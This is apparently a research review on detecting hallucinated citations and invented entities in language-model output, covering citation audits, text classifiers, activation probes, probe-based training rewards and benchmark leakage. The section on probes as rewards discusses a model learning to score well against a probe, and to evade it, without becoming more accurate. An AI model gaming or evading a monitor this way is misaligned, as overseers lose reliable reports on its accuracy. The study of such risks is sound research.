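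The study labelled each citation by searching Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and giving the closest record a match score out of 100. Overlap between the two author lists had a weight of 0.2 in this score. Citations scoring 80 or more counted as real and the rest as hallucinated. By this definition, 41.7% of citations were hallucinated, and the rate for individual models ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate was 26.6% for language technology and AI but 50.1% for structural engineering, which the study attributes to differences in how much of each literature appears in training data.

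The audit also included a control in which the prompt asked models to explain a topic and told them not to cite papers. None of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, and the author concludes that prompts induce citation hallucination. But the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction. It does not show how often they would invent a reference in an ordinary answer.

The author then tested two filters based on agreement. The consensus filter keeps a citation only if several models name it. Of the titles named by one model, 16.5% matched a real record. The share rose to 87.4% for titles named by two models and 95.6% for those named by three or more. The repetition filter needs only one model and keeps a citation if it appears in at least two of the three runs. The citations it kept matched a real record 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared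 only once.

Both results fit the idea that real references recur and invented ones vary. But more than a quarter of the citations that appeared in only one run were real, and a strict repetition filter would discard all of them. This is hard to avoid with open requests, because a model asked for important papers on a topic can choose different real papers each time. Repetition also does not guarantee that a citation is accurate, since 11.1% of repeated citations had no matching record, though some of these may be real papers with wrong details.

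The percentages do not give an AUC. For that, the author would also have to report what share of all real citations and what share of all hallucinated ones passed each filter.

### Classifying citations by their appearance

The audit reports AUCs for a classifier that uses only the citation itself. Its 27 features include the number of words in the title, whether the title contains a colon, the number of authors, the year, the length of the journal's name and whether there is a document identifier. The classifier makes no database queries and is not given the number of models that produced the citation.

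No single feature distinguished hallucinated citations from real ones well. The best was the age of the cited paper, with an AUC of 0.619, followed by the length of the author list in characters, with 0.601. Hallucinated citations had 1.81 authors on average, compared with 2.07 for real ones, and 5% of hallucinated citations used "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones.

Combining the features worked better. The author split the data into five parts, trained each classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. The table shows the average AUC.

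| Classifier | How it combines the features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adds them up with a weight for each | 0.726 |
| Random forest | Averages many decision trees | 0.857 |
| Gradient boosting | Builds trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors | 0.876 |

The author suggests using the classifier to decide which references to look up first, and estimates that this could avoid 40–60% of database searches. This would be very useful, since the method takes less than a millisecond per citation. It would also be the strongest evidence in this section that fabricated items look different from genuine ones, provided that the labels separate the two.

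### What the citation labels measure

Most of the citations that the audit counts as hallucinated closely resemble real papers. Those with match scores between 65 and 79 made up 58.3%, and the author describes them as probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold. Another 31% were near misses, with scores between 50 and 64. Only 6.0%, or about 1,700 citations, had no detectable resemblance to any indexed paper.

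The headline rate therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 65 would reduce the share of hallucinated citations from 41.7% to 17.4%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate would fall from 33.5% to 11.8%, and GPT-5 nano would drop from second to fifth place in the ranking.

A high match score does not prove that the model was citing a real paper, since an invented title can resemble a real one by chance. A separate automated check traced only about 10% of the citations labelled as hallucinated to real papers. Label noise (errors in the labels used to train or test a detector) could therefore be modest or very large. Either way, an AUC based on these labels measures how well the classifier separates close matches from poorer ones, and many of the poorer matches are not fabricated entities in the sense used here.

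Because the match score includes author overlap, an incomplete author list can cause a citation to a real paper to be labeled as hallucinated. Suppose a model gives the right title for a paper with six authors but names only one of them. If the missing names lower the overlap enough, the total falls below 80 and the citation counts as hallucinated. The classifier then learns that short author lists are a sign of hallucination, and part of that pattern would come from the labeling method even if every paper in question existed. Since four of the five best single features describe the author list, this could account for a meaningful part of the AUC.

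The mixture of citations in the data raises further doubts. When models had to recall papers from memory, they hallucinated 55.0% of citations for the prompt about influential papers and 74.1% for the prompt about recent ones. Any combination of these two groups would have a rate between those figures, but the rate for all 69,557 citations is 41.7%, so the data must include citations from another source.

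The audit describes only one other condition that produced citations, in which the model had to select five papers from a list of candidates on the topic, with their titles, authors, years and journals. Even if all these selections counted as real, they would have to make up at least 24% of the data, or about 16,800 citations, to bring the overall rate down to 41.7%. That is two in five of the citations labelled as real. The classifier's training and test data also contain exactly 69,557 citations, so the selections must have been among them.

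This matters because references copied from a list may keep its punctuation, its way of abbreviating author names or its full journal titles. A classifier could get a high AUC partly by recognizing this format, which would not help it with references that a model writes from memory. The audit does not report a separate AUC for recalled citations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The same selections could inflate the agreement results. If several models chose from the same list, they would often pick the same real papers without remembering any of them, and they would tend to repeat their choices between runs. Recalculating both filters on only the recalled citations would show how much of the rise from 16.5% to 95.6% remains.

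Repeated citations may also make the classifier's test too easy. A famous paper can appear dozens of times in the data, once for each model and run that cited it. The author kept the proportion of hallucinated citations equal across the five parts but does not mention keeping copies of the same citation together, so some copies could be in the training data and others in the test data. Decision trees can identify a particular paper from its exact title length, author-list length and year more easily than logistic regression can, so this leakage might explain part of the gap between 0.726 and 0.876. When the author trained the classifier on citations from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, the mean AUC was 0.834, but a famous paper cited by the tenth model could still appear in the training data because the other models had cited it too.

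## The view that the model's internal activations reveal fabrication

A detector that reads only the finished text does not use most of what the model computed while writing it. At every token, each layer of the model produces a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that later layers build on. A probe reads these activations. The argument for using them is that a model mostly invents names when it lacks the relevant information, and that its hidden states differ depending on whether it recognises the person or thing it is writing about.

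If this view is right, a hidden state can hold evidence that token probabilities don't. Even if the model gives "wick" a high probability after "Tobias Ren", the hidden state at the end of the name could reflect that the full name matches nobody in the training data. A probe could then flag the name as the model writes it, without a database or repeated samples. It would add very little computation because the model produces the hidden states anyway.

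### Directions for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in two Gemma 2 models. They prompted the models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

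They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name. A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, so they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. For each direction they calculated a separation score:

separation = share of unknown entities that activate the direction − share of known entities that activate it

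Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known entities. A direction might separate films well but fail on cities, so the team ranked directions by their lowest score across the four entity types. The best were in the middle layers. The top "unknown" direction responded to the made-up player Wilson Brown, film *20 Angry Men* and song "Turquoise Submarine". The top "known" direction responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine".

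The team also altered these directions to test whether they affect the model's behavior. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the hidden states of the chat version of the smaller model made it refuse almost every question about unknown entities. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, but they still suggest that the signal influences whether a model answers.

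However, a model can fail to recognise an entity that exists. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-entity directions responded to these more often. They count this in the method's favour, since the models could not have learned about the songs. But a detector of fabricated entities that relied on this signal would tend to flag these real songs.

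These experiments also used names supplied by the prompt, whereas a detector has to judge names the model produced itself. The closest test was a search for directions that predict a wrong answer before the model starts writing it. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best direction had an AUC of 0.732, which is well above chance but low enough that a probe trained directly on labelled examples could do much better. The direction also responded to news reports that a cause or a person's condition was unknown, so it may represent missing information in general.

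### Prompts and labels

Obeso and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Ferrando's, trained such a probe for long answers. This required thousands of answers with every entity marked as genuine or fabricated. They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that Wei, Yang and colleagues had released with their fact-checker SAFE, but found that it often led to vague, generic answers. They therefore wrote LongFact++, which is about ten times larger and has four parts:

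- about 20,000 questions on 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA
- 500 requests for biographies
- about 1,000 research questions that ask for references throughout the answer
- 500 questions about landmark US court cases

The team chose famous cases because models often refused to answer questions about obscure ones, and a refusal contains no entities to train on. They also told the models to give as many names, dates, numbers and other details as possible. These answers are good for training a detector, but they probably contain more fabrication than a model's ordinary answers.

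Claude 4 Sonnet then extracted the entities from each answer, searched the web for them and labelled each one as supported, not supported or having insufficient information. The last two labels count as hallucinated. Labelling one answer cost about $0.70 and took about 45 seconds. Claude sometimes returned an "entity" that the answer did not contain, so the team discarded any entity that did not match the original text exactly.

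They audited the labels in two main ways. A person checked 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing Claude's labels and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample was small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a larger test, a language model rephrased Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors into 100 of them. The labelling procedure caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

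These two kinds of mistake affect the AUC differently. Claude correctly labelled every altered item it extracted, so the 175 errors it missed were all in text it never extracted. An entity-level test excludes such errors because it scores only extracted entities. But a genuine entity that Claude wrongly flags is counted as fabricated, which lowers the AUC of even a perfect detector.

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia facts are probably easier to check than the claims models usually invent, so the labels on real answers may be worse. The probes' AUCs rose by about 0.01 when Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers. The results therefore depend little on which of the two models labels the answers, though both come from the same developer and may share some mistakes.

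### How the probe learns

The simplest version is a linear probe. For token i, it takes the hidden state hᵢ from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and calculates

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight in w, sums the results and adds a constant b. The function σ turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b, so the language model's output does not change.

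During training, the probe receives a penalty of −log p on a token labelled as fabricated and −log(1 − p) on any other token. With a label such as "born in 2002", where only the year is wrong, this would teach the probe to give high scores to "born" and "in" as well. The team therefore added a penalty based on the span-max rule:

loss = (1 − ω) × token penalties + ω × span-max penalties

The six tokens of "Tobias Renwick-Hale" have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4. The average token penalty is 1.02 (using natural logarithms), mostly because of the low scores for "Tob" and the hyphen. The span-max penalty is only 0.11, because one score of 0.9 is enough to flag the name. If Renwick-Hale were real, the same 0.9 would be a false alarm and the span-max penalty would be 2.30.

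The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns from every token at first and later mainly from the most informative token in each entity. Tokens inside entities also count ten times as much as other tokens. Without this extra weight, the many ordinary words would dominate training, and the loss would penalize the probe more for flagging errors that Claude had missed.

The more powerful version adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights in the layers below the probe. These change the hidden states to make fabricated entities easier to detect. But the model writes with the same layers, so its answers change too. The team limited this by adding a second term to the loss:

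total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty for changing the model

One version of the penalty was the ordinary next-token prediction loss. Another was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answer to the original's. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

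| Probe | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty, which preserves answer quality and lowers AUC by only 0.004. Their main results, however, use the next-token penalty with λ = 0.01. The best published AUCs therefore come from probes that noticeably worsen the model's writing, although the KL result suggests that detection would be almost as good without this damage.

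### Results on long and short answers

The team trained the main probes, for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on about 25,000 answers from five models: those two, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B. They then tested each probe on answers from its own model. The results show how well a probe works on its own model's text, but not how well it would work if trained on that text alone.

The table covers four test sets. LongFact resembles the training data. HealthBench contains medical questions, which the team kept out of training. TriviaQA has short factual questions, and the detector scores only the answer. MATH has math problems with no entities, so the detector gives the whole solution the score of its highest-scoring token. Perplexity here is a token-probability score that ranks tokens in the same order as the likelihood score described earlier.

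| Test set | Detector | AUC, 8B | R@0.1, 8B | AUC, 70B | R@0.1, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.362 | 0.706 | 0.301 |
| | Entropy | 0.742 | 0.287 | 0.712 | 0.303 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.392 |
| | Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.588 | 0.867 | 0.645 |
| | LoRA probe | 0.894 | 0.680 | 0.905 | 0.723 |
| HealthBench | Perplexity | 0.651 | 0.202 | 0.645 | 0.236 |
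| | Entropy | 0.665 | 0.254 | 0.647 | 0.238 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.654 | 0.241 | 0.604 | 0.258 |
| | Linear probe | 0.856 | 0.584 | 0.873 | 0.648 |
| | LoRA probe | 0.896 | 0.680 | 0.906 | 0.712 |
| TriviaQA | Perplexity | 0.902 | 0.751 | 0.812 | 0.505 |
| | Entropy | 0.938 | 0.863 | 0.842 | 0.552 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.910 | 0.750 | 0.810 | 0.553 |
| | Linear probe | 0.918 | 0.765 | 0.948 | 0.859 |
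| | LoRA probe | 0.965 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.949 |
| MATH | Perplexity | 0.714 | 0.156 | 0.780 | 0.430 |
| | Entropy | 0.782 | 0.448 | 0.689 | 0.318 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.852 | 0.577 | 0.793 | 0.398 |
| | Linear probe | 0.845 | 0.574 | 0.864 | 0.688 |
| | LoRA probe | 0.885 | 0.691 | 0.875 | 0.648 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers. On HealthBench, the text-based scores did worse than on LongFact, but the probes did as well as before, even though they were not trained on any HealthBench answers. The team also replicated the LongFact result on the other three models, training each probe on only 2,000 of its own model's answers. The LoRA probes had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 and the linear probes 0.82 to 0.85. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes did about equally well on dates, people, organisations and the other common types of entity.

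However, long answers are a hard test for semantic entropy. To score an entity, the team cut the answer just before it, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings differed. The continuations can differ even if all of them are true, as with answers to any open question, and this could account for some of the gap between semantic entropy and the probes.

On short answers, the text-based scores were much closer, and for the smaller Llama, entropy did better than the linear probe. The TriviaQA test is also easier than the original question set because the team sampled five answers to each question and kept only those the model got right every time or wrong every time. This removed the borderline cases, which are probably the hardest to rank.

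The team also asked the model whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the model for this task helped only slightly. This supports the claim that the activations contain information that is hard to get by questioning the model, though the team acknowledges that other training methods might work better.

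Probes trained on short answers do not work as well on long ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe trained only on TriviaQA had an AUC about 0.10 lower on LongFact than one trained on long answers, whatever the amount of training data. For probes trained on long answers and tested on short ones, the gap was less than 0.05. This matters because trivia answers cost less to label. A program can check them against an answer key, while long answers need the search.

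### What the probes still miss

Obeso and colleagues do not consider their probes reliable enough for practical use. Even the LoRA probes catch only about 70% of the hallucinated entities in long answers when they flag 10% of the genuine ones. In an answer with 45 genuine and 15 fabricated entities, such a probe would typically catch 10 or 11 of the fabricated ones and wrongly flag 4 or 5 genuine ones.

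The team tested the practical drawback by letting a LoRA probe, trained with the KL penalty, interrupt the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped writing and responded that it did not know. The last column in the table follows from the other figures.

| Model | Questions answered | Accuracy on answered questions | Correct answers lost |
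|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 55% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 71% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%. About half of the remaining answers were wrong. A higher threshold would keep more correct answers, but also more wrong ones.

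Another limitation is that many errors are relational, with no fabricated name to flag. Claude often labelled the whole phrase in these cases, which lets the probe learn from some of these errors but makes it less clear what the probe detects.

On MATH, the probes ranked wrong solutions above correct ones fairly well, even though mathematical solutions contain no people or citations. The team suggests that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness. If so, recognising entities is only part of what they detect, and Ferrando and colleagues' directions explain only part of the probes' success.

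### Nonlinear probes and other changes

A linear probe can only weight the numbers in a hidden state and add them up. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can also respond to combinations of those numbers. They trained both kinds of probe on Qwen 2.5 7B with labels from LongFact and LongFact++ prompts. Their loss gives extra weight to tokens that are hard to classify and penalizes high scores on many tokens at once.

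| Test set | AUC, linear | AUC, MLP | R@0.1, linear | R@0.1, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| LongFact-Aug | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 0.173 | 0.689 |

These AUCs are higher than those of Obeso and colleagues, but the two sets aren't directly comparable because Liang and Wang scored tokens, not entities. Most tokens in a long answer belong to no entity, so words that are easy to classify can raise the AUC, as they do in HalluEntity. The text-based scores also differed greatly between the two studies. On TriviaQA, entropy had an AUC of 0.309, far worse than chance, compared with 0.938 in Obeso and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B.

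The comparison between the linear and MLP probes is fairer, but the evidence is mixed. The MLP had a higher AUC on three test sets and a lower one on HealthBench. On LongFact its AUC was 0.051 higher, but its recall at 10% false positives was only 0.013 higher. On LongFact-Aug, its recall at the paper's threshold was 7.8%, compared with 58.0% for the linear probe. The paper's accuracy figures match its AUCs to four decimal places in every row, which is almost certainly a reporting error.

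Removing parts of the loss one at a time gave a more useful result. Without the term that scores whole spans, AUC fell by only 0.013 but R@0.1 fell by 0.171. This supports training on whole entities as well as single tokens. It also shows that AUC can drop only slightly even when a detector catches far fewer fabrications at a usable threshold.

Researchers have since varied which hidden states a detector reads. Liang and Wang score each token from its own hidden state, as the linear probe does. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) compares this approach with networks that read the hidden states in sequence, so one token's score can depend on its neighbours. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) includes a setting where the detector reads the hidden states before the model starts its answer. A warning at that stage could prevent a bad answer but could not show which name was invented.

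A probe does not have to run while the model is writing, either. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) fed saved answers back through the model that had written them and compared the hidden states with those from the original run. The two sets were almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.999 (1 means two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction). An archive of old answers could therefore be enough to test a new probe, if the original model is still available.

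The same study labels whole responses, which makes the base rate vary widely between models. With answers of up to 1,024 tokens, 85–91% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses counted as hallucinated, compared with 4–5% of Llama 3.3 70B's. GPT-5 mini assigned the labels from memory, without a search, so some of this difference may reflect errors that it could not recognise.

### Probes as training rewards

A probe can also help train a model to fabricate less. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding factual accuracy is normally expensive because every claim has to be checked. The team estimated that 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search as the judge. With probes, the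 cost was about $3,800.

The researchers used Gemma 3 12B and the LongFact++ prompts. Gemini extracted almost five million entities from 76,849 answers, about 65 per answer, and checked each one twice with web search. It labelled 22.9% as not supported and 11.6% as having insufficient information, which included every entity on which the two checks disagreed. The researchers then trained four probes. One finds where each entity begins and ends, and another uses the activations from the whole entity to estimate the probability that it is hallucinated. The other two rate how well the model has dealt with an entity after it was flagged.

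When the second probe flags an entity, the system asks the model, in a separate context, whether to keep, correct or retract it. The model has to replace the mistake with a true statement to correct it, but only has to admit the mistake or the uncertainty to retract it. The probe for that type of response then scores the result, and the score is part of the reward.

The flagging probe had an AUC of 0.94 in validation, where Gemini had already marked the entities. In use, it relied on the first probe to find the entities, and it had to read the activations of the newly trained model. At a threshold of 0.7, its recall was 56–61% and its precision 85–88%. A probe with an AUC of 0.94 in validation can therefore miss about four in ten hallucinated entities in practice. Its ranking did not necessarily get worse, since a strict threshold can give low recall even when the AUC is high.

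Overall, the system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide this figure into three parts:

- 35 percentage points came from inserting the corrections and retractions into the answer, which made the rest of it more accurate.
- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves.
- 10 points came from the trained model hallucinating less in the first place.

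Only the last part reflects a change in how the model writes unaided. With the same probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so much of the benefit came from flagging entities while the model was writing. Without inserted corrections, the trained model averaged 63.4 entities per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it did not improve simply by making fewer claims.

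The team used Gemini for both the training labels and the final evaluation. If Gemini systematically rejects certain real entities, a system that learns to avoid them will appear to improve. They checked samples by hand, but evaluating with a different judge would be a stronger test.

A model trained against a probe may also learn to get high scores without becoming more accurate. To reduce this risk, the team ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that training could not change the activations the probes used. After training, the probes selected equally good corrections and retractions whether they ran on the frozen copy or the new model, and the team saw no sign of evasion, though they caution that longer training might change this. The rewards came only from the probes that score corrections and retractions, so the experiment did not test whether a model would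 learn to evade the probe that flags fabricated entities.

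## The view that high scores reflect familiarity and wording, not truth

A detector can get a high AUC without any information about truth if the fabricated items in its test differ from the genuine ones in some other way. A probe might respond to whether the model is recalling something it has learned, which often coincides with being right. A text classifier might respond to the style of whoever wrote the false answers. Sceptics argue that such differences explain much of detectors' published success. If so, detectors should fail when a false answer is as familiar, or as naturally worded, as a true one.

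### Recall without truth

Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. This is false, but the two names often appear together in training data, and the same association would help the model write correctly that he lived there. If the model has no information about Brenda Johnston and writes that she was born in Portland, the city is only a guess.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states differ between recalling and guessing, but hardly at all between true and false recall. They took facts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata, turned them into 12,293 sentences to complete, and gave these to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They then sorted the wrong answers with a causal test:

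1. Run the model normally and record the probability of each possible next token.
2. Run it again while blocking attention to the person's name, so that later tokens cannot draw on it.
3. Measure how far the probabilities have moved.

For the last step they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero if blocking the name changes nothing. If a wrong answer's result exceeded the average for correct answers, the team called it an associated hallucination, meaning that the model had relied heavily on its associations with the name. They called the other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

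The team then tested how well several signals separate each type of hallucination from correct answers. The table gives the AUCs for Llama.

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the hidden states of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
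| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every signal works well on guesses and poorly on false associations. For Mistral, the last-token probe had an AUC of 0.92 on guesses and 0.63 on false associations. The paper gives two different sets of figures for two of the other Mistral signals, but the gap is large in both sets.

Page views are particularly useful evidence for the sceptics because they detect unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes do, despite containing no information about the model or its answer. A probe could therefore get most of its AUC on these errors by estimating how famous the person is.

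Part of this gap is expected from how the hallucinations were sorted. Unassociated hallucinations are defined as answers that the name influenced relatively little, so a probe that uses attention to the name should detect them easily. But Cheang and colleagues also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, and this affected associated hallucinations and correct answers in much the same way. The last-token states of these two groups also had similar geometry. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between examples had fallen to about 0.2 in each group, compared with about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations.

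A training experiment supports the same conclusion. The team trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering those it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it did not learn to tell the last two groups apart.

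How much this matters depends on how common associated hallucinations are. They made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers. If a single probe had an AUC of 0.69 on these errors and 0.93 on the rest, its AUC on all of Llama's wrong answers would be about 0.89, which would hide the weaker result. The share also rises with fame, from about 1% of wrong answers about the least-viewed people to 29% for the most-viewed. A detector tested mainly on obscure people could therefore look better than it would on the people users usually ask about.

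All of these tests use short completions with one correct answer. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not extend to long answers, where most fabricated entities in Obeso and colleagues' data occur.

### Learning a false pattern

The Wikidata experiment relies on associations the models had already learned. To control the strength of the association, Wang, Dong and colleagues invented 20,000 people in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025). Each person had a first name, middle name, surname, date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. The team linked surnames to particular attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. A person's attribute followed the surname with probability ρ, and otherwise the team chose it at random.

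They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, each written in 50 different ways, and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They compared detectors based on token probabilities, entropy, attention and a linear probe. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but all became much weaker as ρ rose towards 0.9. The same happened when they taught the invented biographies to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. The AUCs appear only in graphs, so it is hard to say exactly how far they fell.

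When surname and birthplace are strongly linked (high ρ), the model can answer confidently about someone it has never encountered by following the surname. That answer is usually right, but the name doesn't show whether the person is an exception. A record of her birthplace would reveal the error if she is, but no detector that relies on the model alone could.

Wang and colleagues also analyse this mathematically, using a regression model that predicts a label of +1 or −1. In some regions of the input space, one label is correct 99% of the time. Elsewhere, each label is equally likely. With enough data, the size of the model's output on new inputs approaches

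0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

in the predictable regions and 0 elsewhere. If a detector flags only outputs whose size falls below a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, it will miss unseen inputs in the predictable regions, including the 1% for which the model is wrong.

The proof counts any confident prediction about an unseen input as a detection failure, even if the prediction is correct. Ranking wrong predictions above correct ones is much easier. Suppose 90% of new inputs fall in predictable regions and the detector flags all the others. If it catches 85% of the wrong predictions and flags 5% of the correct ones, its AUC is 0.90. The theorem shows that confidence cannot distinguish memory from inference, but it does not show that errors are undetectable from confidence.

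The team then tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models on SimpleQA. They took each model's most common answer from ten runs and measured how often the names in the question and the answer occur in the same Wikipedia articles:

overlap = articles mentioning both ÷ articles mentioning either

As overlap increased, the models became more confident and repeated the same answer more often. On the two smaller models, where the team could test the full range of detectors, every detector became less accurate, and most were barely better than chance in the highest-overlap group.

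A wholly invented name appears in no Wikipedia articles, so an answer containing only that name would have zero overlap. The hardest cases in this test are therefore real names in false relations. This is still a serious weakness, but it doesn't show whether detectors can find invented names.

### Benchmarks that contain the answer

Another objection concerns the tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detection methods on six test sets, using 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It evaluates all the methods on Llama 3.3 70B, but only a few on the other 11 models.

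Four of the six datasets reportedly put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. For example, a question about where Edith Marlowe moved might come with "Durham" marked as correct and "Manchester" marked as a hallucination. A probe that reads the model's hidden states could then pick up the label from the prompt, regardless of what the model knows about Marlowe. The other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, contain freely written responses that experts or an automated judge labelled afterwards.

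To measure the leak, Hussain and Kantarcioglu calculated the similarity between the words of the hallucinated and correct answers, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The table compares their reported AUC for this score with the AUCs of three of the detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B. SAPLMA is a linear probe on one layer, and DRIFT, their own method, is a linear probe on the differences between four upper layers.

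| Test set | Answers in prompt | Text similarity | SAPLMA | DRIFT | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Legal (court cases) | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on documents) | No | – | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
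| HaluBench (mixed questions) | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The 0.98 on HaluEval is the most striking figure, because it suggests that word comparison alone can solve the benchmark. But the printed formula cannot produce it:

score = cos(hallucinated answer, correct answer)

The similarity is a single value for each pair of answers, but an AUC is calculated from a score for each answer. If both answers in a pair receive the pair's value, the hallucinated and correct answers have the same set of scores, so the AUC is 0.5 for any number of pairs. For example, if two pairs have similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, two of the four comparisons between hallucinated and correct answers are ties, one is in the right order and one is in the wrong order.

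The researchers may instead have compared each answer with the correct one. A correct answer would then match itself perfectly, so the AUC should be close to 1 on any set where the reference is the correct answer being scored. The 0.71 on MedHallu does not fit that explanation. Either way, the score requires the reference answer, which a detector would not have, so the 0.98 is weak evidence about what a classifier could learn from a single answer's wording.

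A separate experiment gives better evidence of a leak. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the HaluEval test with freely generated responses, DRIFT's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The new responses may have differed in difficulty as well as format, but such a large fall is hard to dismiss. The leak does not help every method, though, since SAPLMA and most of the older detectors scored close to chance on HaluEval even with the answers in the prompt.

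On RAGTruth, the researchers state that all the methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and that none was significantly better than chance. But their table lists an AUC of 0.78 for a probe on how much the activations vary across ten sampled responses, and 0.39 for another method, PRISM. If the 0.78 is correct, RAGTruth is not the unsolved problem they describe.

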